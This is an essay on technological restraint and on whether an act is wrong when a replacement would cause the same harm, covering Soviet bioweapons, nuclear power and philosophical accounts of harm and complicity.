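In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. At about the same time, it greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated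 meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) says Soviet biological weapons are the best example he can think of where a government secretly did something most people consider unethical. Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviets would follow the United States in giving up biological weapons would have been badly wrong.

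The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so it did not replace the American one. If Nixon had kept the American programme, there would probably have been two large programmes instead of one, with twice as many laboratories from which a pathogen could escape. It is harder to say whether his decision affected the Soviet expansion. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. Some historians suspect that American intelligence added to this disbelief by feeding Moscow false reports of continuing weapons work through double agents. An openly verified end to the American programme might have been more convincing, though a government determined to cheat could have ignored that too.

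For the next two decades, the United States lacked a weapon that its main rival had. It suffered no obvious harm, probably because it could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons, much as most of Oppenheimer's committee had proposed to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with atomic ones. A country without another deterrent would have taken a bigger risk. Both superpowers knew how to make biological weapons and had good reason to fear each other, yet one stopped making them and the other expanded its program, so the rivalry did not determine what either would do.

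### Nuclear power in Italy and France

Civilian technologies can also take different courses in similar countries. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations where an actor might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others.

Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 the country's last reactors had closed. Voters rejected a revival in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. Neighboring France has long generated most of its electricity in reactors. Scientists in both countries knew the same physics, but politics decided how much nuclear power each country built.

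AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries resisting nuclear power gave up $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Korzekwa thinks public support for present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken". Resistance to nuclear power is therefore evidence that societies can refuse a valuable technology, but not that they choose well which technologies to refuse.

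Italy also imports French electricity, so French reactors have replaced some of the output that Italy gave up. But refusing a technology can also affect other countries. According to Korzekwa, each doubling of total nuclear capacity at first cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. From about 1970, public opposition and regulation slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply. Costs then rose, steeply in the United States and more gently in France, which discouraged further building. High interest rates and poor management probably also contributed.

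### Counting what nobody built

Maas thinks that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because the weapons that states abandoned are less well remembered than those they built, if they were recorded at all. His examples include "death dust" radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. In a comment on another essay, he says his full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study.

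Maas also warns against assuming that a state that gave up a technology must have known it would not work. The warning is fair, but some of the cases do look like technologies that few people wanted. Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima had no obvious target. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation.

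A case counts against inevitability only if somebody could have built the technology, expected to profit from it, and gave it up for a reason other than cost or failure. Korzekwa's main doubt about his own group's cases is whether the developers expected to profit. A faster covid vaccine would have been extremely valuable to the world, but perhaps not to Pfizer, so the company may not have shown much restraint in forgoing riskier trials.

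Solar geoengineering raises a similar doubt. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has done it yet, since the costs of warming are still fairly low. He finds the earlier lack of research more telling. Scientists largely avoided the subject until 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. The number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years, which suggests that restraint can end very quickly when it depends on a small profession's disapproval.

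These lists can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies there have been. The lists of simultaneous inventions have the opposite fault, since they contain only things people did invent. A few well-documented cases of restraint are enough to refute the claim that competition always wins, but they don't show how likely restraint is for the next technology. Maas himself expects restraint to be harder for AI than for many of his cases, partly because AI is profitable at intermediate stages and no single institution controls it.

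### The value of delay

When a technology is certain to arrive, the value of delaying it depends partly on when people will have a defence against it. Suppose the technology would kill 1,000 people a year from 2030 until an effective defence arrived in 2040. Delaying the technology until 2035 would save 5,000 of the 10,000 lives. If this also delayed the defence until 2045, it would only postpone the deaths. For this reason, some writers recommend what Maas calls differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies while slowing hazardous ones.

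Delay is also worth less if progress builds up during a pause and then arrives in a rush. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches for historical cases of this. It notes that a pause is a useful comparison for policy only if it had an external cause, rather than resulting from the technical work becoming harder. The slowdown in nuclear construction had at least partly external causes, and it was followed by rising costs rather than a rush of cheap reactors.

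How much a partial refusal achieves depends on the hazard. As Korzekwa notes, someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power stations about twice as bad as one, so each station a country does not build reduces the danger. A single release of a contagious weapon, however, could start a pandemic. The American renunciation removed one possible source of such a release, but people everywhere were still exposed to whatever Biopreparat was making.

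## Is an act wrong if the harm would have happened anyway?

The factual premise is often weaker than the people who rely on it suggest, but sometimes someone else would do the same work. A chemist who turns down a job in a weapons laboratory may know that an equally able applicant will start on the same day instead. The replacement argument then depends entirely on its moral premise, that an act is permissible if refusing to do it would prevent none of the harm.

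### Glover's weapons scientist

The scientist in Glover's paper admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons. He also says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover worries that the same argument would permit someone to become a hired killer or the chief torturer for the South African police (he was writing during apartheid), since somebody else is always willing to take the job. Few people would accept the argument from a torturer, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to explain why it should be rejected. Glover was sympathetic to consequentialism and wanted to see how much of our ordinary judgement it could support.

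Some acts seem to make no difference when in fact they do. A donation to famine relief may save one person and leave the famine looking just as bad. Glover thinks the scale of the problem misleads us, because we would think one life very important if we were not comparing it with millions. People who defend Australian coal mines as a "drop in the ocean" risk making the same mistake.

Other acts have effects too small for anyone to notice. Someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage may prolong everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Each additional heater makes the blackout slightly longer, which Glover contrasts with voting, where an extra vote usually doesn't change whether a candidate wins or loses.

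Glover illustrates the point with a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of beans. A week later they feel uneasy about doing it again, until one of them notices that each bowl holds a hundred beans and that nobody gets any noticeable pleasure from a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, and each bandit still takes a hundred beans, the equivalent of a whole lunch, but he thinks he has harmed nobody. Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, an act too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm and not as zero, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

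Most people's shares of the harm are much smaller than that. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) describes a class discussion in which one student objected that everyone in Los Angeles adds to the polluted air but nobody adds much, so a share of the harm may not be enough to make an act wrong. Another student thought Glover wanted only to show that we cause harm more often than we realise.

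Either way, the principle does not answer the weapons scientist's argument. Suppose a spare bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home. The villagers then lose every bean whichever bandits take part, and if one bandit stays at home, the spare steals his share instead.

People often reply to arguments like the scientist's by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects this reply because the question has to describe the act fully, including everything that affects its results. The scientist should therefore ask what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted such a job whenever someone else would otherwise take it. This gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone. Some philosophers would leave other people's behaviour out of the description, but this could lead to much worse results.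 A state that relies on deterrence might conclude that every country should disarm, disarm by itself, and risk being destroyed.

Glover finds a more promising reason to refuse the job in its side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the applicant who replaces him would probably not have done. His refusal may also slightly damage the reputation of weapons work among colleagues who respect him. An objector could say that whoever accepts the job improves its reputation by the same amount. Glover replies that the disappointed applicants would probably just grumble about the shortage of scientific posts, whereas someone who refuses on principle gives the others something to think about. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite.

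The scientist might take the job and secretly work as slowly as he could without getting sacked. Glover warns that it is hard to confine such deception to one part of life. The scientist might also become disgusted with himself, even if he still believed his reasons were sound, and people who have lost their self-respect find it harder to act morally in general.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer of them buy it, which reduces confidence further. A small political party may gain votes because it looks as though it could win. Weapons research might spread in the same way if each respected scientist who joined made it easier for the next to join. A refusal could start a spiral in the other direction, but only if other scientists heard about it, and Rotblat's colleagues did not know why he had left.

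Side effects cannot always defeat the argument. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. His refusal would influence hardly anyone, though a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might influence many people. If someone no worse than him would certainly take the job instead, a consequentialist may have to conclude that he can take it.

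Glover also suggests that if people generally believed this, they would use it to excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour, often without checking whether they really made no difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a later version of the same course notes, describes the solution he discusses, called esoteric morality. The principle is kept secret from most people, because widespread belief in it would do harm even if it were true. On this view, a company that openly defends its sales with the replacement argument has a problem, because it encourages others to use the argument too.

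### George and Jim

Bernard Williams doubted that consequences could explain everything that matters in these cases. He set out his objections in the second half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), after J. J. C. Smart had defended utilitarianism in the first. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total happiness.

His first example is George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. George's health is poor, and his children are suffering because his wife has to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

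In the other example, Jim is on a botanical expedition when he comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers in a South American town. The captain offers him, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

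According to Williams, a utilitarian will say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot, and will regard both answers as obvious. Williams thinks the answer about George is wrong and the answer about Jim is probably right, but not obviously so. He objects that utilitarians, even when they reach the right verdict, leave out the idea that people bear a special responsibility for their own acts that they do not bear for anyone else's.

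Utilitarians hold us just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have saved nineteen people. But he would not have made Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "you leave me with no alternative".

George's case shows how negative responsibility can damage a person's integrity, by which Williams means the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions. George may have built his life partly around opposing chemical weapons. A utilitarian asks him to treat this commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and to give it up because a more zealous chemist wants the same job. Other people's plans would then decide what George does, and Williams thinks it absurd to demand this of him.

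Williams also disagrees with Glover about side effects. George is not a public figure, and other chemists have probably made up their minds about weapons work, so his refusal is unlikely to influence them. His guilt should not count for much in a utilitarian calculation either, because if taking the job has the best results, a utilitarian must regard the guilt as a mistake. Williams compares it to the discomfort that prejudiced people feel at the presence of a harmless minority, which we would not want to count as a reason for removing the minority. He is right that guilt alone cannot turn a good choice into a bad one. But Glover's worry about self-disgust was partly that it makes people behave worse later, and a utilitarian has to count that even if the feeling is irrational.

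Both examples involve better-us arguments, because refusing would make things worse for the victims. If George may still refuse, then a chemist whose replacement would be no worse than himself may surely refuse too. But a critic of the replacement argument has to show that this chemist *must* refuse, and an appeal to integrity alone is not enough. An arms manufacturer may have built his life around his company just as George has built his around opposing chemical weapons. If deep commitments justify George's refusal, they give the manufacturer a similar reason to carry on. To distinguish the two, we have to ask whether their commitments are good, so we still have to explain what is wrong with helping to make the weapons.

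### Killing a doomed villager for jellybeans

Many people who reject consequentialism still think Jim may shoot. Christensen points out that the nineteen lives he would save are not their only reason. If the captain had offered to spare the villagers in return for Jim killing someone from a neighbouring village, whom the captain had no plan to kill, many of the same people would say that Jim must refuse. So even non-consequentialists seem to care that the person Jim kills would have died anyway.

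Victor Tadros changes the case so that Jim can no longer save nineteen others by killing one villager. The soldier intends to kill the villager, but if Jim does it for him, the soldier will give Jim some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager would be no worse off and Jim would get some sweets, yet Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill.

If Tadros is right, that the victim would have died anyway can help justify the act but is not enough by itself. In Williams's version, Jim acts to benefit the group his victim belongs to, whose members plead with him to do it. In Tadros's version, Jim acts only for his own gain. George has both kinds of reason. Working more slowly than the zealous chemist might protect the weapons' eventual victims, and the salary would help his children.

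The size of the gain probably matters too. If the soldier offered Jim not jellybeans but medicine that would save his dying daughter, many people would hesitate to condemn Jim for accepting, though they might still think he acted wrongly. Most people who use the replacement argument have more at stake than jellybeans and less than a child's life, but the profit from selling cigarettes to one fourteen-year-old is nearly as trivial as the jellybeans.

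A consequentialist who counts only the direct results must say that Jim should kill for the jellybeans, because the villager dies either way and Jim gets the jellybeans. She can object that killing for a trivial reward might damage Jim's character, or that soldiers might make the same offer to other visitors. But it would be odd if the main reason not to shoot the villager were the effect on Jim or on future visitors. She could also argue that we distrust the example because in real life we can almost never be sure that someone is doomed. This reply is better and helps explain why the case feels uncomfortable, but many people's judgement does not change even when they accept for the sake of argument that the villager will certainly die.

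### The assassin with a backup

Someone who uses the replacement argument may shorten it to "we did no harm". This is true on the counterfactual account of harm, a common view in philosophy, which holds that an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The account works well in most cases, such as when a thief leaves his victim £50 poorer. The account also covers harms that the victim never notices, as when a careless clerk throws away a letter offering her a job.

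On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This account has difficulty with pre-emption, in which one cause produces a harm that a backup would otherwise have produced. Suppose an assassin shoots a woman dead while a second assassin watches from another window, ready to fire if the first does not. She would have died anyway, so the first assassin has not left her worse off. The second has not harmed her either, because he only watched. The account therefore implies that neither assassin harmed her, even though the first killed her.

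Philosophers have tried to avoid this result in several ways. One is to compare the times of death more precisely, which helps a little. If the backup would have fired a second later, the shooter shortened the woman's life by a second. But this makes the murder only as bad as the loss of that second, and if the backup would have fired at the same instant, the shooter didn't shorten her life at all. If the backup would have tortured her before killing her, the account implies that the shooter benefited her.

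Alastair Norcross argued in 2005 that whether an act counts as harmful depends on which alternative the context makes relevant. We naturally compare the shooting with nobody shooting the woman, and on that comparison the shooter harmed her. But it is hard to know when to ignore a backup. We cannot always ignore it, because a surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg benefits the patient only if we count the infection that would have killed him. Ignoring only the backups in which someone acts wrongly doesn't work either. If a passer-by breaks a woman's arm while pulling her out of the path of a murderer's car, we have to count the murder she escaped to see that he did her good. Without a rule for choosing the comparison, the shopkeeper will compare his sale with the other shop's, while the child's mother will compare it with no sale.

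Neil Feit proposes that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. Derek Parfit had earlier made a similar suggestion about sets of acts. The woman would have lived if neither assassin had been there, so perhaps the two of them harmed her jointly. But this counts the backup, who never fired, among those who harmed her, and it does not explain what the shooter did to her that the backup did not.

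A more drastic repair is to stop comparing the victim's life with how it would otherwise have gone. Seana Shiffrin, for example, has argued that to harm people is to cause them to be in a bad condition, such as pain or disability. On a view like this, what the backup would have done makes no difference to whether the shooter harmed the woman. But the clerk who threw away the letter may have put nobody in a bad condition, and philosophers disagree about whether death is a condition a person can be in. The view also depends on what causation is. If an act causes a condition only when the condition would not have occurred without the act, the backup creates the same problem again. Lawyers face this problem when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act.

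Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that no account of harm does everything philosophers want, and that they would do better to stop relying on the concept. The replacement argument would still fail if they did, because hardly anyone needs a definition of harm to know that the shooter did wrong.

A better definition would not refute the argument either. Kagan (2011) points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialists, strictly speaking, care about how history would have gone if the agent had acted differently, not about which events the act causes. A consequentialist can therefore agree that the shooter harmed the woman and also hold that she would have been no better off if he had stayed at home. So pre-emption undermines the claim "we did no harm", but not the claim "our refusal would have helped nobody".

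### Chickens, thresholds and substitutes

Kagan is mainly interested in cases where many people do the same thing and the results are bad, although each person seems to make no difference. His example is a supermarket that sells chickens from factory farms, and he assumes that a chicken's suffering outweighs a customer's pleasure in eating it. The butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens suffer, but the one who buys the 25th triggers a new order.

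Customers do not know which purchase will trigger the butcher's next order for 25 chickens, so each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. The expected harm from buying one chicken is therefore the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for each bird he sold.

The general argument runs as follows. Let *n* people perform an act that brings total benefits *g*, shared equally among them, and let one of the acts trigger a total harm *B*. Each person is certain to produce *g*/*n* of benefit and has a 1/*n* chance of triggering the harm. The expected value of each act is

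*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*

If the total harm is greater than the total benefit, the act's expected value is negative. A consequentialist can therefore condemn the act in advance, even though it will most likely make no difference.

Julia Nefsky published a reply to Kagan the same year. The calculation calls for caution because the chance of triggering the harm may be well below 1/*n* in practice. A butcher who expects to throw some chickens away may not change his order when sales fall slightly. Kagan acknowledges that the calculation does not cover acts whose effects are real but imperceptible. In one of his examples, a thousand people can each flip a switch on a torture machine, and no single switch adds enough current for the victim to feel the difference.

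He also rejects assigning each person an equal share of the total. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each could claim five of the lives, the fifth person could justify staying with the group instead of leaving to save someone else who would otherwise die. Glover avoids this case by limiting his fractions to harms that come in degrees, but Kagan doubts that we can learn anything about what a person's own act changed from that person's share of the result.

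Kagan's chicken argument works because a customer who leaves the shop without a chicken reduces the number sold by one. If someone else will buy that chicken instead, the number sold stays the same. Suppose one chicken is left on the counter and the next customer has already decided to buy it. If the first customer puts it back, the butcher still sells it and is just as likely to order another crate. The first customer still doesn't know whether this sale will trigger an order, but she can't prevent the order by refusing to buy.

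If there is a probability *r* that the next customer will buy the chicken instead, the first customer's expected effect falls from one chicken to 1 − *r* chickens. This calculation is still useful against sellers who treat a very likely replacement as certain, but if replacement really is certain, expected value gives no reason to refuse.

### Rights and one's own acts

A non-consequentialist can say that the murdered woman had a right, against the shooter in particular, that he not kill her. He violated it even though someone else was ready to do the same. She had the same right against the backup, and the only reason he did not violate it is that he never needed to fire. On this view, killing her was wrong whether or not it shortened her life.

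Jim's case may differ partly because people can waive some of their rights. The villagers are pleading with him to accept the captain's offer, and if the one he shoots agreed to the risk, that person may have no complaint against him. Tadros's villager has not agreed to anything and has no reason to.

It is harder to argue that someone violates rights by supplying a weapon than by using it. When a policeman fires tear gas at peaceful protesters, he violates their rights directly, but the manufacturer only made the violation possible. To condemn the manufacturer, a critic must also claim that knowingly taking part in the violation is wrong. The weapons scientist is even less directly involved, because he may never know who will use his work, or whether anyone will.

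Christensen's objection that arms sellers exploit the victims' bad position applies to suppliers. But the objection is to profiting from that position, so it would not apply to George if he took the job only to slow the research down.

Butterflies and Wheels takes the simpler view that whoever does a bad thing is responsible for it, and no less responsible because someone else would have done it. Even a utilitarian may have some reason to care who acts. Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, imagines two people applying for a job in which whoever is hired will unavoidably injure somebody unfairly. If one applicant has a weaker character, injuring someone may make him more likely to commit further injustices, so it would be better for the other to get the job. This reason depends entirely on what the applicants do later, whereas for Williams it matters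 who does the injuring even if nothing else follows from it.

An act that makes no difference might also be wrong because it is unfair. Glover contrasts someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with someone who does not vote, which gives nobody extra work. The Pomona College notes reply that not doing your part can be unfair even if it burdens no one. If so, a company that takes over sales its competitors have given up on principle may treat those competitors unfairly, even if customers would have got the same product elsewhere. This objection applies only where there is a shared restraint to undermine, and it concerns what the company owes its competitors more than what it owes the victims.

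### Clean hands

Consequentialists suspect that people who refuse when refusing helps nobody are mainly protecting their own virtue. Glover discusses this under the name of the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover sees some value in this attitude because when people act independently, others feel less pressure to conform and defer less to the powerful. A consequentialist can accept this reason, since it concerns a benefit to other people. Glover is much less sympathetic to keeping one's hands clean at other people's expense. For example, if Jim refuses to kill one captive, nineteen others die whom he could have saved.

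Williams takes the accusation of squeamishness seriously but thinks it assumes what it needs to prove. Someone who calls Jim squeamish is asking him to treat his horror at killing as merely an unpleasant feeling, which would obviously matter less than nineteen lives. But to Jim, the horror expresses his belief that killing would be wrong. He may be mistaken, but calling the belief a feeling does not show that he is. In a later essay, Williams added that a person can act with integrity without thinking about his own integrity. For example, a doctor who refuses to help torturers may be thinking only of the people they torture.

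The accusation of self-indulgence is also much weaker against someone who refuses despite the plain replacement argument. Jim's refusal would lead to nineteen more deaths, and George's might lead to worse weapons. But if a substitute would do exactly the same harm, refusing leaves the victims no worse off. The person who refuses gives up a salary or a profit, which hardly seems self-indulgent. A consequentialist can still call the sacrifice pointless, or unfair to the person's children if they go without.

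### What each side has to assume

The plain replacement argument works only if a rival is certain, not just willing, to do the same harm just as soon. Refusing must also do no good, either by influencing other people's choices or through what the person who refuses does instead. Finally, the argument assumes that only an act's results can count against it, at least when somebody else would otherwise do the same. On that assumption, Jim may kill the villager in exchange for jellybeans, because the villager would be killed anyway.

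A critic who agrees that only results matter has to show that replacement is less than certain or that refusing has good side effects. Often this will not be hard, but she has no objection when the facts favour the seller. A critic who thinks other things matter too can accept all the seller's facts, but she then needs a reason against the act that does not depend on what the substitute would have done, such as the victim's rights or the wrongness of exploiting someone who is already doomed. The reason has to be strong enough to rule out killing for jellybeans but not so strong that it rules out Jim's saving nineteen people, unless she is willing to say that he should refuse. To use it against companies that sell weapons, she also needs it to apply to people who help others do harm, not only to those who do it themselves.

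## Can someone be complicit without changing the outcome?

Most people who use the replacement argument design, make or sell things that somebody else uses, such as tear gas or napalm. If they do wrong, it is through complicity, which means moral responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, someone else's wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened just the same without them.

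Suppose an engineer works for a company that makes tear gas for a police force. She and her employers know the police will fire it at peaceful protesters. She designs a new canister and spends her salary on herself. Ten equally able people applied for her job, and any of them would have started on the same day and produced much the same canister. If she had turned the job down, the protesters would have breathed just as much gas.

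### Taking part

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference they make. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen flew on the raids, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent, but each intended to do his part in burning it.

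On this view, the engineer is complicit because she intends to do her part in supplying the police, while the ten applicants are not, since they never took part.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, defends the same idea with the case of the government lawyers who advised on interrogation after September 11. Their memoranda argued that American laws against torture did not protect many of the detainees. Kutz regards the lawyers as complicit, even though he thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened if they had refused to sign off. Some may have happened before the lawyers wrote anything, in which case officials wanted cover for what they had already done.

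Kutz thinks causation matters to complicity, but that a possible effect is enough. If someone gives a burglar a spare set of tools in case his own break, and the burglar never needs them, the gift changes nothing. In Kutz's view, the giver is still complicit because the gift could have made a difference.

Critics reply that an intention is only a bad attitude if it contributes nothing. It is odd to say that an airman shares responsibility for the fire in Dresden if his plane never left the runway, even though he meant to burn the city. Kutz's view is also harder to apply to companies that sell to anyone who pays. The tear-gas company knows what the police will do but may not care whether they do it, and knowing about a project is not obviously the same as joining it.

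### Making a difference through someone else

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that complicity always requires a causal contribution. He starts from Solzhenitsyn's resolve that lies would not come into the world through him, and concludes that a wrong cannot come through someone who contributed nothing to it. Both the person who commits a wrong and the accomplice affect what happens, but the accomplice does so by affecting what the other person does.

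This seems to clear the engineer, since the police would have gassed the protesters without her. But she affected how they did it, because they used her canister. In a similar case from Kutz, a burglar who uses borrowed tools might have committed a similar burglary without them, but not that particular one. Gardner (2008) also argues in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* that accomplices contribute causally in several ways, which leaves room to count the engineer as complicit.

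But if we describe the event in enough detail, almost anything makes a difference to it. Whoever chose the colour of the canister also affected the gassing, though the protesters have no reason to care about the colour. If we describe the event more broadly, as the police gassing the protesters, neither that person nor the engineer made a difference. Gardner needs a description on which the engineer's contribution makes a difference but trivial ones don't.

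Gardner also sympathizes with the view that we should care as much about preventing other people's wrongs as about avoiding our own. On that view, someone who refuses a job may be complicit in what a worse replacement does, because she failed to prevent it. Gardner adds that we can usually control our own conduct better than anyone else's, so we should normally concentrate on our own. The argument about worse replacements doesn't help the tear-gas engineer, because her replacement would have been no worse.

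### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They ask how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose, and how much she contributes. The size of her contribution depends partly on how essential it is and how close it is to the wrong itself. Her contribution need not turn out to be essential, as long as it realistically could have been.

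The engineer's contribution is fairly close to the wrong, since she designs the thing that hurts people. She also knows how the police will use it. But she does not share their purpose, and her contribution is hardly essential because ten other people are ready to make it. Lepora and Goodin can therefore call her complicit, but less so than a specialist whom the company could not replace.

This compromise is attractive because it lets replaceability count for something without excusing everything, but it is not obvious that replaceability should reduce blame at all. Suppose a clerk schedules torture sessions. If unemployment rises and more people want his job, his contribution becomes less essential, but he does not seem any less to blame.

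### Contributing without being decisive

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Julia Nefsky argues that someone can contribute to an outcome without being decisive. In an example from Parfit, many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to an equally large number of thirsty men. One pint, shared among so many, makes no difference that any of them could notice. Nefsky holds that pouring it can still help if, at the time, the men might go thirsty partly because too few people pour. Once that danger has passed, another pint is superfluous.

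She is mainly concerned with reasons to help, but the same test can be applied to harm. With eleven willing people for one vacancy, the police will almost certainly not go without canisters for lack of engineers to design them, so the engineer's contribution looks superfluous. If engineers had begun to refuse such work, as the napalm producers did before 1967, a shortage would be possible, and anyone who accepted the job would be helping to prevent it.

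Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg reach a different verdict. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that we can have a reason not to contribute to a harm that will happen anyway, if contributing brings it closer to happening. The two philosophers develop a matching account of blame in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023). Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window to upset them. If she had not thrown her stone, Billy would have thrown one a moment later. On their account, Suzy is to blame for the broken window because her lack of concern for the couple caused it, and this requires two things:

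- An unbroken chain of events leads from her lack of concern to the broken window. No such chain starts with Billy, who walked away.
- Her lack of concern made the breakage more *secure*, meaning that more would have had to change to prevent it. As things were, both Suzy and Billy would have had to care about the couple. If Suzy had cared, only Billy would have had to change.

Gunnemyr and Touborg also discuss three boat owners, Ann, Beth and Claire, whose cheap paint destroys the life in a lake. The lake would have survived if any two of them had switched to a safer paint. Ann says that her not caring made no difference, because Beth and Claire did not care either. Beth and Claire can each say the same. Each assumes that her own attitude could have been different but the others' could not, so their three views of the case are inconsistent. Gunnemyr and Touborg therefore think we should allow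 that everyone involved could have cared enough.

By the same reasoning, the engineer seems blameworthy. Suppose she and the ten applicants all care too little about the protesters. The job would have gone unfilled only if all eleven had cared enough to refuse it. If she had refused, only the other ten would have had to change. Her indifference therefore made the harm slightly more secure, and she is the only one of the eleven whose actions connect her to it.

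But this count leaves out the engineer's chief executive. Suppose the chief executive could have cancelled the contract alone. One change of heart would then have been enough to prevent the harm, whether or not the engineer took the job. On a simple count of changes, her indifference no longer makes the harm more secure, so she is not to blame for it. Gunnemyr and Touborg could reply that a chief executive's change of heart is a bigger change than an applicant's, but to condemn the engineer they would have to count it as bigger than all ten applicants' changes of heart combined. They also cannot treat the chief executive's attitude as fixed, because they forbid Ann to do the same.

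### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose the company never uses the engineer's canister and keeps selling an older one. Kutz would still regard her as complicit, because she did her part in the project. Lepora and Goodin could agree if the company might have needed her design. On Gardner's view, she did not contribute to the injuries unless she helped in some other way, such as by encouraging her colleagues. Gunnemyr and Touborg would not blame her for the injuries either, since her work has no connection to the injuries. Kutz seems right that she behaved no better than if the company had used her design, but Gardner's view better explains why an injured protester would have less to hold against her.

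The company cannot use the engineer's replaceability to prove its own, because having ten applicants for her job does not mean there are ten rival manufacturers. If the company refused the contract, the police would have to find another supplier, which might take months and might fail. By Lepora and Goodin's standards, its contribution is more essential than hers, and by Nefsky's it is less likely to be superfluous. The company also chose the customer, while the engineer could choose only whether to work there.

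Sometimes the positions are reversed. A rare specialist may be very hard to replace at a company that has dozens of competitors. Her refusal might delay the company's product by a year, but a competitor's product could harm the public almost as soon.

### Taking the job in order to do good

MacAskill asks which careers an altruist has most reason to choose, not which are permissible. He argues that it is often better to earn and give away a large salary from a morally controversial job than to give away less from an innocuous one. He calls a job morally controversial if there is usually a strong reason, apart from the consequences, to avoid jobs of its type, such as those in the arms industry. Replaceability is supposed to show only that Sophie, his petrochemical engineer, leaves nobody worse off. His argument also relies on her donations, which leave some people better off. The tear-gas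 engineer cannot use this argument because she gives nothing away.

MacAskill also considers jobs where a replacement would harm different people. A trader who speculates on wheat can make food prices less stable for the poor, and her replacement would make different trades that hurt other people. If she does less total harm than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train towards fewer people. If she does as much harm or more, her donations must do far more good than her trading does harm, and the harm must be an unintended side effect.

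He refuses to extend the argument to "reprehensible" careers, such as those of hit men and concentration camp guards. He thinks an altruist could hardly bear to do such work, that doing it might discredit the idea of earning money to give away, and that the reasons against such work that do not depend on consequences are much stronger. But a camp guard may be just as replaceable as a petrochemical engineer, so replaceability cannot explain why one job is acceptable and the other is not.

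MacAskill grants that integrity gives George, the chemist who opposes chemical weapons, a strong reason to refuse the job. But many graduates have no deep commitment against the work, and some have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A campaigner who hates oil companies because they damage the climate might protect the climate better by working for one and donating her salary. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

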